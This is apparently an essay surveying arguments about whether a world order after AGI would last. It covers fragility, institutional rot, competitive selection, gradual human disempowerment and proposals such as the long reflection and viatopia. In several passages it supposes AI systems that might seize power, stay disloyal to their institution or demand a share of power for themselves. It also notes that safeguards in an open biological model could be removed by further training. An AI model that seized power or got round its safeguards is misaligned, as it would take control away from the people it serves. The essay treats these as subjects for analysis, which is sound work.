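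Nielsen's evidence is partly historical. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. A few years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about the lithium and not the atmosphere. Both cases suggest that nature contains dangers that even good scientists can overlook.

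Nielsen also doubts that safeguards inside AI systems can last. Evo 2, a biological model trained on about 128,000 genomes, is bad at generating viruses that infect humans because its developers left such viruses out of the training data. But they released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks it is almost certain that someone could quickly remove the safeguard by training it further. He compares aligning a powerful AI system to making matches "safe" for fire. Societies control fire from the outside, with building codes, alarms and inspections, and as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on controlling it.

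On this view civilization must solve the alignment problem "over and over again". Even if AI systems replaced humanity, they would have to worry about their own successors. Nielsen describes an order that must be maintained. He agrees with Bostrom that surveillance will be part of maintaining it but fears that a trusted central authority would probably lead to authoritarianism. He hopes for methods that limit the watchers by design, such as encrypted screening of DNA orders, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system on that principle.

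Nielsen's argument is strong as long as many groups can build powerful AI, because a safeguard on one system doesn't constrain the others. It is weaker if one dominant institution controls all the hardware. That institution would still need upkeep, but it could assign the work to AI systems that never tire of it. The argument for fragility then depends on whether those systems stay loyal and competent.

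### Fragility without a black ball

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (*Futures*, 2020), David Manheim argues that a civilization could bring itself down with only the white and grey balls from Nick Bostrom's urn, which stand for technologies that are beneficial, mixed or moderately harmful. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, the parts of civilization will come to depend on one another so heavily that a shock sufficient to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

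The simplest model is a system that needs every one of its parts. If part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F₁*)(1 − *F₂*)…(1 − *Fₙ*).

A system that needs all ten of its parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, has about a 10% chance of failing that year. With a hundred such parts, the chance is about 63%. Farms once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from the neighbours when something broke. Manheim points out that a modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers, and that its neighbours depend on the same ones.

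Shared dependencies are hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers that thought they had several suppliers of metallic paint discovered that those suppliers all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Companies also have too little reason to look for such weaknesses. At worst a company goes out of business, however much its failure harms everyone else, so it will spend less on resilience than society would want.

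Moderate precautions can make things worse. If engineers prevent most small failures, civilization may keep building on a flaw for decades. In the landscape from the earlier sections, the ball lies still while the ridge around its valley gets lower. By the time the flaw causes a disaster, the safe version may be four or five steps back, and the tools and skills needed to return to it may be gone.

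Manheim is unusually clear about what would refute the hypothesis. It would fail if future technologies favoured robustness over efficiency in every critical field, if resources became so abundant that spare capacity cost almost nothing, or if people got good enough at finding hidden weaknesses to fix them in advance. Advanced AI could plausibly bring about the second and third, so automated repair is a better reply to Manheim than to Bostrom. AI systems could map every supplier's suppliers, and might prove mathematically that a failure in one program can't spread to another.

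The reply is weakest when nobody has anticipated the fault. In an ecosystem, many species can often do the same job, whereas engineers usually provide a backup nearly identical to the original. Manheim argues that this protects against the failures they expect and little else. The permanence argument has the same problem, because voting among copies of one mind fails when all of them share a flaw. Several quite different designs would help, but they would be harder to maintain, and the institution would have to make sure that all of them still serve its goal.

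Policing would do little about this kind of fragility, because nobody intends the collapse. A world government might reduce it by paying for resilience that individual firms neglect. But if it put the whole world on one set of systems, a single fault could affect everyone.

### Why complex systems rot

Programmers usually end up throwing large programs away, even though software doesn't wear out. The economist Robin Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* explains why. Programmers change a program to add features or to suit new hardware and new customers. The changes are haphazard, and parts that were once separate come to depend on one another, so each further change takes more work. Programmers can "refactor" the code (reorganise it without changing what it does), but this only delays the point when someone writes a replacement from scratch.

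Hanson sees similar rot elsewhere. Legal codes grow more complex and harder to change, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms tend to grow more slowly than young ones, organisms age, and empires fall. Some larger systems don't seem to rot this way, since new parts can replace those that decay. The biosphere keeps accumulating innovations even as individual organisms die, and an industry with many diverse firms keeps improving even as individual firms decline.

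If a world government rotted, there might be nothing to replace it. Hanson argues that as outside competition weakens, politicians become freer to fight one another, suppress dissent and entrench themselves. He notes that innovation falls when a few firms dominate an industry, and that strict regulation coordinated across countries helped make nuclear power expensive. He presents rot as a neglected risk of global governance but doesn't claim to have proved that it would happen. He also asks whether a very simple, modular world government would avoid it.

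*Civs Rot* suggests that a civilization rises when its culture happens to become unusually good, and declines when the culture drifts back toward the average. Growth slows first, and wealth and size decline later. But luck can't be the whole explanation. A pianist who gives one perfect concert will probably play a little worse the next night, but will still be an expert. An empire that grows by luck also gains soldiers and taxes that should help it win the next war. If success only led to more success, the first great empire would still rule the world. Something must counteract these advantages, and it must get stronger as the organisation grows.

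One such force is what an organization stands to lose by trying anything new. A company with billion-dollar customers loses a lot whenever its best people spend a month on an idea that will probably fail, whereas a start-up loses almost nothing. It therefore makes sense for the large company to keep improving what already works, but a series of such decisions can leave it adapted to conditions that no longer exist.

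Conflict inside an organisation can also make it fragile. People in a small group mostly prosper if the group does, but in a large one the group's survival seems assured, and people get ahead by beating their colleagues. A Roman emperor had more to fear from a popular general than from the Goths, so weakening the army could be his safest choice even if the empire lost a province as a result. Large organisations are also harder to monitor, so parasites multiply. If they multiply after a delay, the organisation may first grow far larger than it can sustain once they have taken their share, and then collapse instead of settling at a smaller size.

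AI staff who shared the institution's goal would remove most of the internal conflict, but exploration would still be a burden, as it is for even a perfectly loyal organisation. On the other hand, rigidity usually brings down a company or an empire because a rival adapts better. A dominant institution has no rivals, so it might decline for a very long time without being replaced. Theories of decadence can therefore predict that a world order will become poor or inept without implying that it will soon end.

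Institutions can also decay from within, without a rival or a disaster. *How institutions decay*, by Herzog and colleagues, focuses on this kind of decay. Even people who joined an organisation for its ideals can lose sight of its goals, and its rules then start to fail.

### Immortality is not stability

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* suggests that AGI systems could be immortal and might let some group impose its values forever. Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality doesn't lead to stable values or to a takeover.

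Cities, nations and clubs can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it degrades over time. People change their values within a single lifetime. A long life also doesn't bring power over others. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. It is easy to imagine a world of immortal AI systems in which none dominates. Hanson thinks MacAskill's prediction depends on a single AI system improving so quickly that it outgrows everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth indefinitely would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

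These points show that immortality is not enough for lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues, who published their detailed argument later, don't claim that it is. They rely on exact copies, regular resets and a monopoly of force, none of which a city or a club has. Hanson's examples do show that stability would have to come almost entirely from these safeguards. He also doubts that an AI system's values would form a separate module that learning leaves untouched, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that the values may not be separate in this way.

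One can accept that AGI makes some kinds of lock-in more likely and still doubt that any group will stay unchanged and equally powerful for ages. This view gives a reason to oppose seeking lock-in. For example, delaying AI by a century for more alignment research would probably make lock-in only slightly more likely, and it could restrict innovation and cause rot on a large scale. Hanson similarly worries that any body strong enough to enforce MacAskill's proposed limits on competition between values might itself freeze values.

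### Can AI repair the rot?

Software is the best place to test whether automated repair can stop rot, because AI systems already do much of the work there. Hanson's old objection to starting again is that total replacement often fails because the live system keeps changing while programmers build the new one, according to an interview summarised in Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*.

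Speed may overcome that objection, since a live system can't change much in a couple of days. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a widely used programming tool, in a different language. *The Pulse* reports that the agents went through all 535,496 lines in about two days, with two adversarial reviews of each change, and then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that kept the new version from compiling. Willison (2026), in *8th July 2026*, recalls the old rule against rewriting a large program from scratch and says coding agents "change that equation".

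According to research reviewed in *SlopCodeBench* (2026), code written by language models gets worse as they repeatedly modify it, and their refinements introduce defects that correctness tests don't catch. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a more encouraging case, in which three engineers directed agents that produced about a million lines of code in five months, and the rate of work was still rising. But five months is a short time in the life of a large system. The useful measurement is how an agent's change affects what later agents can achieve on the same code, as in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026).

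If agents can rewrite everything every few years with little effort, the mess they make in between may not matter. Rot would then be a continuing drain on resources, and an order that could sustain the drain would survive. Living things seem to have managed this. Individual organisms age, but some generalist species have stayed adaptable through many changes of environment. Evolution may prevent rot in a way engineers haven't discovered, or keeping those species from rotting may have taken vast resources over billions of years.

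Whoever repairs a system has to know what it is for. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) describes three kinds of debt distinguished by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey. Technical debt is in the code and makes it hard to change. Cognitive debt builds up when people stop understanding the system. Intent debt builds up when nobody properly records the goals and constraints that should guide it. The Bun agents had little trouble with intent because they could see from the old program what the new one should do. An AI system that rewrote a legal code would have to work out which odd clauses were mistakes and which protected somebody.

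A partial answer in favor of permanence is that the institution could restart a stored copy of a founder, who could explain the original rules. But the founder would know nothing about a safeguard that an official added 4,000 years later after a near-disaster, and restoring the original rules would delete it. The institution could keep records and stored minds from every period, but the repairers would then have much more to reconcile.

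Adapting also causes rot, so an order that stopped changing would rot much less. The argument applies most to a civilization that keeps growing, inventing and meeting new conditions, and least to one that bans new technology and repeats the same routines for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that this stagnant kind of order could last.

### More shocks in a calendar year

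An order after AGI might be no more fragile than earlier ones and still end sooner because major shocks come more often. Suppose that each major shock, such as a war, a destabilising invention or a sudden shift of power, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the order. With one shock a year, the order has an even chance of lasting about 693 years. With a hundred a year, it has an even chance of lasting about seven. At that rate, it would have to survive a hundred million shocks to last a million years.

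AI could increase the number in several ways. Nielsen notes that humans, who work slowly, discovered all the threats known so far, and that superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. Power could also shift faster. A country whose economy gains 2% a year on its rival's takes 35 years to double its relative size. If AI raised that gain to 30% a year, doubling would take less than three years, and a treaty based on the old balance of power might be out of date before countries ratified it.

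Defences may not speed up to match. Society often responds to a new threat through laws and coordinated action, which Nielsen says move at the speed of institutions. Bostrom says states can argue over an agreement for decades, and a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build. Yet a laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to kill millions. There might be only hours or days of warning. He concludes that the means of control might have to exist before anybody knows what threat they are needed for, so this argument, too, can lead to a tightly controlled order.

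AI systems could also speed up the defence. If an institution's officials thought a hundred times faster, a hundred shocks a year might seem to them like one a year. Automated repair would be most effective against threats that machines can handle alone, such as a software fault, and least effective when the response has to wait for a factory, a vaccine trial or human consent. People could save time by letting AI systems make the decisions that need human consent, but if they wanted to preserve an order in which humans govern themselves, handing over enough of those decisions would end it.

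The supply of shocks may also be limited. If civilization will make only so many dangerous inventions, making them faster leaves less time to prepare but otherwise brings the danger forward without adding to it. The result would be a violent century followed by quiet, as MacAskill expects once technology matures. But Nielsen thinks almost all possible technologies will never be invented, no matter how long anyone explores, because their number grows so explosively with complexity. New technologies would then never run out, though the dangerous ones still could, or the ones that anyone could develop without the dominant institution noticing. Faster events make an order permanently fragile only if serious new shocks keep coming and no one gains enough control to stop them.

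## The case that competition decides the outcome

The future might be predictable even if nobody ever gains enough control to stop change. Regimes could rise and fall for a million years while competition kept pushing them all the same way, because whatever spreads best ends up with most of the land, people and machines. On the landscape from the first section, the ball never comes to rest, but the ground slopes in one direction. People who take this view agree with the case for fragility that no particular order lasts, and with the case for permanence that the far future may have settled features, though these may be features nobody wanted.

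### Futures that nobody chose

Farming is the standard example. It fed more people from the same land than foraging did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers, and most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future like this, in which competition produces a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. The term doesn't cover competition that someone sets up on purpose, such as an election.

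Competition could settle the future in two ways. Once there is little left to invent, the practices that win at that level of technology may keep winning indefinitely. Competition could also change what the competitors want. Digital minds that are easy to copy and edit might evolve to enjoy work more or to fear failure more, and Bostrom has imagined them ceasing to be conscious if consciousness doesn't help them compete. If their descendants later ended the competition and deliberately chose a future, they would choose it using values that competition had shaped.

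Competition seldom seems so harsh today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at some cost to their economies, and nobody conquers them for it. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. Technology has changed so fast in recent centuries that no set of institutions has had time to spread across the world before conditions changed again. MacAskill expects the end of invention to help an order last, but on Assadi's account it would also give the most effective institutions time to outcompete and eliminate the rest. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether anyone is still competing by then.

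If Assadi is right about the past, humanity has had little control over its future to lose to AI. Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's paper, points out that no generation gets to choose the future while competition or random drift is strong. Nobody decided that slavery would become common or that states would grow more complex. Garfinkel thinks these changes owed more to technology and economics than to drifting values. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it did. Humanity could still lose a rare opportunity to take control for the first time, but that is a loss only if the people who took control would have chosen something better than what would have happened by default.

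### What could stop the competition

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give a competitive advantage. States could also coordinate without a government above them. For example, in the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots and moved along one spot each day, policing one another without outside authority. Finally, defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could live as it liked and ignore its neighbours.

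Suppose an evolutionary future is inevitable if all these conditions are absent. Its probability is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If each condition has an even chance of holding when the earlier ones fail, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. For it to fall below 1%, each condition would need a chance of about 79%. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, and uses the calculation only to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. The figure could be higher, because a world government might tolerate the competition or fall apart. One that ruled for a million years and then dissolved would have governed for only a small part of the time that Earth can support life. The figure could be lower, because rivals without a government, a treaty or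 strong defences might still compete too weakly to shape everything.

AGI could preserve a government's goals and help states enforce agreements, but it could also produce the easily copied minds on which selection would act fastest.

### Takeover or selection

Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that MacAskill's idea of values locking in mixes two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids any deviation from its values. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition among many evolving groups in a stable universe gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson guesses that the institutions MacAskill wants for limiting this competition would make values converge much faster than the competition would. He suspects that many people favour regulating competition because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values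 would lose.

Selection can act on values only if some values help their holders compete better than others do, and after AGI that might no longer be true. Today someone who loves leisure usually earns less than someone who loves work. But a sufficiently capable and patient agent could copy whatever strategy wins, then use the resources it gained to pursue its real goal later. A lover of poetry and an AI system that wants only paperclips would build the same factories and the same defences, and differ only in what they did afterwards. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption. If it holds, selection won't favour any values over others, and whatever mixture of values exists when AGI arrives may persist.

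The assumption fails if keeping a goal slows an agent's growth. An agent that cares what its successors value has to check each new design before trusting it, while an agent that only wants powerful successors can skip the checks. Suppose this gives the careless group a growth advantage of 0.1% a year. If the two groups start out equal, the careless one would be about 2.7 times as large after a thousand years and about 22,000 times as large after ten thousand. But this calculation assumes that there is always more territory to gain. If the two groups have already divided all of it and can easily defend their shares, the careful group keeps its half.

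### What good values might cost

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined such costs in "Can goodness compete?", a talk at the July 2025 workshop on post-AGI equilibria. According to Schaeffer's notes, he distinguished several versions of the problem that need different remedies.

Carlsmith expects human workers to be hopelessly uncompetitive after AGI, but he doesn't think human values must be uncompetitive too. Parents can protect the children they love by hiring a guard stronger than themselves. AI labour could likewise serve human values if engineers knew how to direct it toward them. The extra time and money this takes is called an alignment tax, and better engineering could reduce it.

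Competition can also leave every competitor worse off. Both sides in an arms race would rather have smaller arsenals, and groups racing to colonise space might use up resources they would all rather have saved. Because everyone wants the waste to stop, a binding agreement would solve the problem, though reaching one may be hard.

A rival that likes the waste is much harder to deal with. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even a paperclip maximiser would object, since it needs the matter for paperclips, but the locusts lose nothing they care about, so they have no reason to negotiate. More ordinary values could also be a handicap. People who refuse to lie, or who have fragile human bodies to protect, may lose to rivals without those concerns.

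The obvious remedy is to stop such agents from arising or growing powerful, but that could require a frightening amount of central control. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of that control anyway, at least against locusts. He is less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts would still have to build spaceships and outthink their rivals, and consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence.

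He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. If success depends on the setting and on the other competitors, competition might cycle through the same states, or end in different places from different starting points. Even someone confident that competition will shape the future could then have no idea where it leads, which is a serious problem for the claim that the direction of change is predictable.

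Another speaker at the workshop applied the idea to institutions. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so a technology that looks harmless can make life worse by giving an advantage to institutions that limit welfare. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The premises are close to platitudes, but the conclusion follows only where competition is fierce enough, which is harder to establish.

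Carlsmith assumes that a good future needs powerful agents who care about good things. Goldstein and Salib reject this assumption in *Liberalism Forever*, arguing that markets raise welfare even when everyone in them is selfish. They acknowledge that the economic theorems behind this claim equate welfare with people getting what they prefer. Markets also give more weight to the preferences of those with more money. If machines that felt nothing owned nearly everything, trade could be perfectly efficient but benefit hardly anyone.

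### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition could push people aside even if no AI system ever seizes power. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and decide what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that none of these systems can run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

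Firms need workers, so they pay them, and workers spend the money on things they want. Labour had received around 60% of US economic output for over a century when the paper appeared. If AI does the work more cheaply, that money goes elsewhere, and firms that insist on human decisions lose to firms that don't. Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them, but AI systems could create and spread ideas without needing healthy human followers. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might never do so.

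Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against rules that would protect workers. If the state responds by paying everyone an income, citizens who used to fund the state come to depend on it, while the state needs them less and less. Giving voters more power over the state helps less if AI-made culture shapes what they vote for. People might live comfortably throughout. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them.

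The process could begin before any AI system works on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work will already have started to drift away from those values.

Owners can have AI systems that do what they want and still have little choice about how to use them, because an owner who uses them less profitably loses business to one who uses them more profitably. Farming spread through similar pressure, even though farmers controlled their tools. This is a reply to the objection that the scenario merely combines two familiar dangers. On that view, if AI systems do what their owners want, power should end up with the owners, who are human, and if they don't, the problem is misalignment. *Thoughts on Gradual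 Disempowerment* makes roughly this case, and treats the idea more as a useful way of looking at both dangers than as a separate risk.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* contains a stronger objection, which is that the feedback in the scenario only makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People losing their jobs and influence would probably organise against the change, and their opposition could slow, reverse or redirect it.

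### Can voters keep control of the money?

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument about the state by pointing to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to give them a say. They argue that a state living on taxes from AI profits would likewise have little incentive to represent its people. *Position* (2026) repeats the comparison and concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. It also claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false. Those governments provide many benefits to citizens who have little power to remove them, which is much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

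Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison with rentier states fails. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's account of such states, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, the income must come mainly from abroad and only a few people are needed to collect it. A Gulf state typically owns its oil, whereas AI systems in a liberal society would belong to private citizens. Those citizens could refuse to pay or threaten to halt production, so the state would still need their cooperation. Norway has large oil revenues but remains responsive to its voters.

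They also expect voters to demand redistribution long before they starve. If redistribution gave people enough money, they would remain the economy's main customers, so it would keep making what they want. Even if one private company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to expropriate it and share the proceeds. Goldstein and Salib also don't think wages must collapse. Even if AI were better at everything, people might still find well-paid work, provided that AI didn't outbid them for scarce things they need to live, such as energy.

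Goldstein and Salib are right about the definition, and their point about ownership exposes a gap in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which says little about who would own the AI. But in many countries, much of the income from AI might go to foreign owners, beyond the reach of local voters. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a foreign company that runs a country's AI and books its profits elsewhere. In this model, ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing from the company in the long run, though a special digital levy works. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the European Union. If foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds, the income paid to them escapes the consumption tax and, where countries tax capital by the owner's residence, the capital tax as well. A country whose AI firms sold worldwide would live increasingly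 on income from abroad, which is the condition Beblawi set.

The reply also depends on who owns the AI at the start. Redistribution would spread ownership, and a state that relied on many owners would have to listen to many people. But if a few people owned everything at first, the state would need only their cooperation, and they could use that leverage to block redistribution. Either arrangement could sustain itself. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its example suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall, but it is less informative about countries with weak institutions.

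A vote to expropriate a company has an effect only if the police and army enforce it. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues more generally that democratic institutions depend on the underlying distribution of power. Goldstein and Salib themselves rely on a theory in which elites extend the vote because the poor might otherwise revolt. They consider what would happen if revolt became impossible, and answer that new technology may also arm citizens and that AI agents with goals of their own may demand a share. But on Bostrom's hypothesis, the weapons citizens would use would devastate civilization unless governments watched everyone, and the AI agents might demand a share only for themselves.

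They also admit that expropriating or heavily regulating an AI company would slow growth. A country without rivals might happily accept this, but one with ambitious rivals may fall behind. Redistribution is then one of the competitive disadvantages that Carlsmith worries about, and voters can sustain it only if rival countries redistribute too, or if they are safe from rivals that don't. Goldstein and Salib are therefore more convincing on the narrow question of oil states, and they give good reason to expect that established democracies would share the wealth at first. Over the longer term, Kulveit and colleagues have the stronger argument, because votes are a weak protection for people whom neither the economy nor the army needs, though they have not shown that the loss would be irreversible.

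### A model in which lost capacity never returns

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, uses a mathematical model to argue that institutions would reach that point through ordinary incentives. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems amplify whatever attracts attention, institutions rush from crisis to crisis, and human deliberation comes to seem too slow.

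The model has three variables. *C* is capacity, the ability of human institutions to contest and change what AI systems recommend. *D* is delegation, the share of decisions made without human deliberation. *S* is salience, the degree to which AI systems amplify attention-grabbing events. Delegation rises when salience rises or when capacity falls. Capacity then changes each year according to

*Cₜ₊₁* = *Cₜ* (1 − *δDₜ* − *αuₜ*),

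where *uₜ* is 1 if people leave their capacity unused that year and 0 if they use it. Sahoo sets *δ*, the erosion caused by delegation, at 0.08, and *α*, the loss from disuse, at 0.09. With complete delegation and disuse, institutions would lose 17% of their remaining capacity every year.

In Sahoo's model, institutions that start with high capacity can limit delegation, while those that start with low capacity tend toward losing all of it and delegating everything. In the baseline run, they pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions and reserving some attention for important problems delays this to 25 to 35 years.

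The equation doesn't support the more hopeful outcome very well. The expression in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity can never rise. It holds steady only if people delegate nothing and keep using the capacity they have. Delegating one decision in ten would reduce capacity by 0.8% a year, halving it in about 86 years. Capacity would eventually get close to zero even if it started high, though that would take longer.

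Sahoo tested the result by varying *δ* between 0.03 and 0.15 and *α* between 0.02 and 0.15. The point of no return ranged from 8 to 50 years, but the end state never changed, which Sahoo treats as evidence that the conclusion is robust. The end state could hardly have changed, because none of these values lets capacity grow. Real institutions can train new staff. If training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, then with Sahoo's baseline values capacity would settle at about 23% of its full level under complete delegation and disuse. It would settle at about 56% if institutions delegated half of their decisions and kept using their remaining capacity. Sahoo argues that such rebuilding would lose the competition for funds to AI and crisis response, which may be true, but the equation assumes this from the start.

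The supporting evidence is also thin. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. He equates this with a fall from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which can't be right, since the total runs to trillions. Even if the dollar figures are sound, they show that a government neglected prevention for 17 years, not that it had lost the ability to reverse course, and AI had little to do with its budget for most of that time.

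## The case for fixed procedures and open outcomes

If people lose influence once they can no longer contest decisions, one remedy is to protect their ability to contest them above everything else. A society could keep its rules for making and correcting decisions fixed, and leave its laws, goals and moral beliefs open to change. People who take this view agree with advocates of permanence that something should last, but they want it to be these rules rather than any goal.

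MacAskill's example is the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. In an April 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled that about forty people debated for three months what the country should look like and agreed on a set of procedures. They locked in these procedures, which left later decisions open. Giving absolute power to one family instead would have left later generations far less room to change course.

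### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have both argued for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe and takes its time to work out what it should do with the future. Ord's *The Precipice*, as quoted in *What is existential security?*, makes it the second phase of a three-phase strategy. Humanity would first reach a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, then reflect, and only then set about achieving its potential.

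*Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord, who describes the ultimate aim as a final answer to the question of which future is best. The answer might be a moral truth, if there are any, or whatever people would agree on after an ideal process of reflection. Where reason can't settle a dispute, he would look for the best compromise, and he discusses rival worldviews dividing the galaxies between them. He guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more before committing to one vision. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes other proposals, the longest of which allows for millions of years.

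The loss from delay would be small compared with what is at stake. A civilization that could last a billion years would lose 0.0001% of that time by waiting a thousand years, whereas settling the galaxy based on a moral mistake might forfeit most of the future's value. *For A Deep Reflection* adds that AI systems may soon make decisions much better than humans, so it makes sense to wait for their help with choices that will matter for billions of years.

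More time to think doesn't help much if the thinkers are the problem. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans can't safely build or oversee powerful AI, and that lack of time to think isn't the main reason. *Reading List Preview* asks who would take part in the reflection. People who enjoy centuries of moral philosophy might decide that anyone who still disagrees with them hasn't reflected enough, and lose sympathy for the rest of humanity. It also asks how anyone would know the reflection had finished, since an error everyone shared would look exactly like agreement.

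The phases may also be hard to separate. *Long reflection* notes the objection that reducing existential risk often means giving up moral options. For example, the worldwide surveillance Bostrom discusses might protect civilization from easily made weapons, but installing it would settle, before the debate about the good life had begun, how much privacy people can have.

### The lock-in paradox

A society that fixes nothing may not stay open for long. In *What We Owe the Future*, quoted at length in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that cultural evolution would then determine the future, and that the ideologies with the strongest armies would suppress all the others. People therefore need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. He would protect certain forms of free speech so that better ideas can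 spread. He also suggests international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

Fixed procedures are compatible with open outcomes because the features that stay fixed differ from the ones that stay open. A town that forbids building on its roads takes one option away from every landowner but keeps all the other plots reachable. The difficulty is that whoever decides what to fix can only use the values they already hold. Free speech, for example, suits a faith that welcomes argument better than one that forbids blasphemy.

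In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill writes that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory" instead of parochial and unreflective. On this view, openness is itself one of the values worth entrenching.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a more general target. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines "viatopia" as a society on course for a near-best future, even if nobody can yet say what that future would be. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers climb to see where to go next.

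The essay contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians try to design the ideal society directly, and their designs have usually looked dreadful to later generations. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. But many huge problems will come at once when superintelligence arrives, and protopianism offers no way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of possible futures, and debate in which better arguments win over time. The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, so even this deliberately open idea requires some things to stay fixed.

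A note in the newsletter edition from Forethought formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. A best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

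Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 54, so it meets the formal definition. If the bad outcome is a dystopia worth −20, the expected value falls to 46 and the society no longer qualifies. A society certain to get a future worth exactly 50 also qualifies, although it has no chance of a near-best future, which MacAskill describes in the interview as one at least 90% as good as the future could be. The formal definition is therefore looser than the informal one.

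The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but MacAskill no longer thinks the waiting period must be long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue their own visions, anyone can leave, and no community can impose its vision on another.

When the interviewer asked whether viatopia was vacuous, MacAskill agreed that it was mainly a framework for organising thought. Viatopia does rule out some plans, such as giving an AI system one's favourite moral theory and putting it in control of the world. He also concludes from it, more controversially, that power should be widely distributed. He thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken values even after reflecting, and would reflect less without equals to argue with.

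MacAskill hopes that groups with different values would trade instead. People who care mainly about what happens nearby could look after the Earth, while people who want as many happy lives as possible could settle other star systems, and both might get nearly everything they want. Two groups that both want all the stars, but for different kinds of happy life, would have much less to offer each other. His biggest worry about this arrangement is extortion, in which people threaten to do something others abhor unless the others give them what they want.

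### Markets and elections as ways to find mistakes

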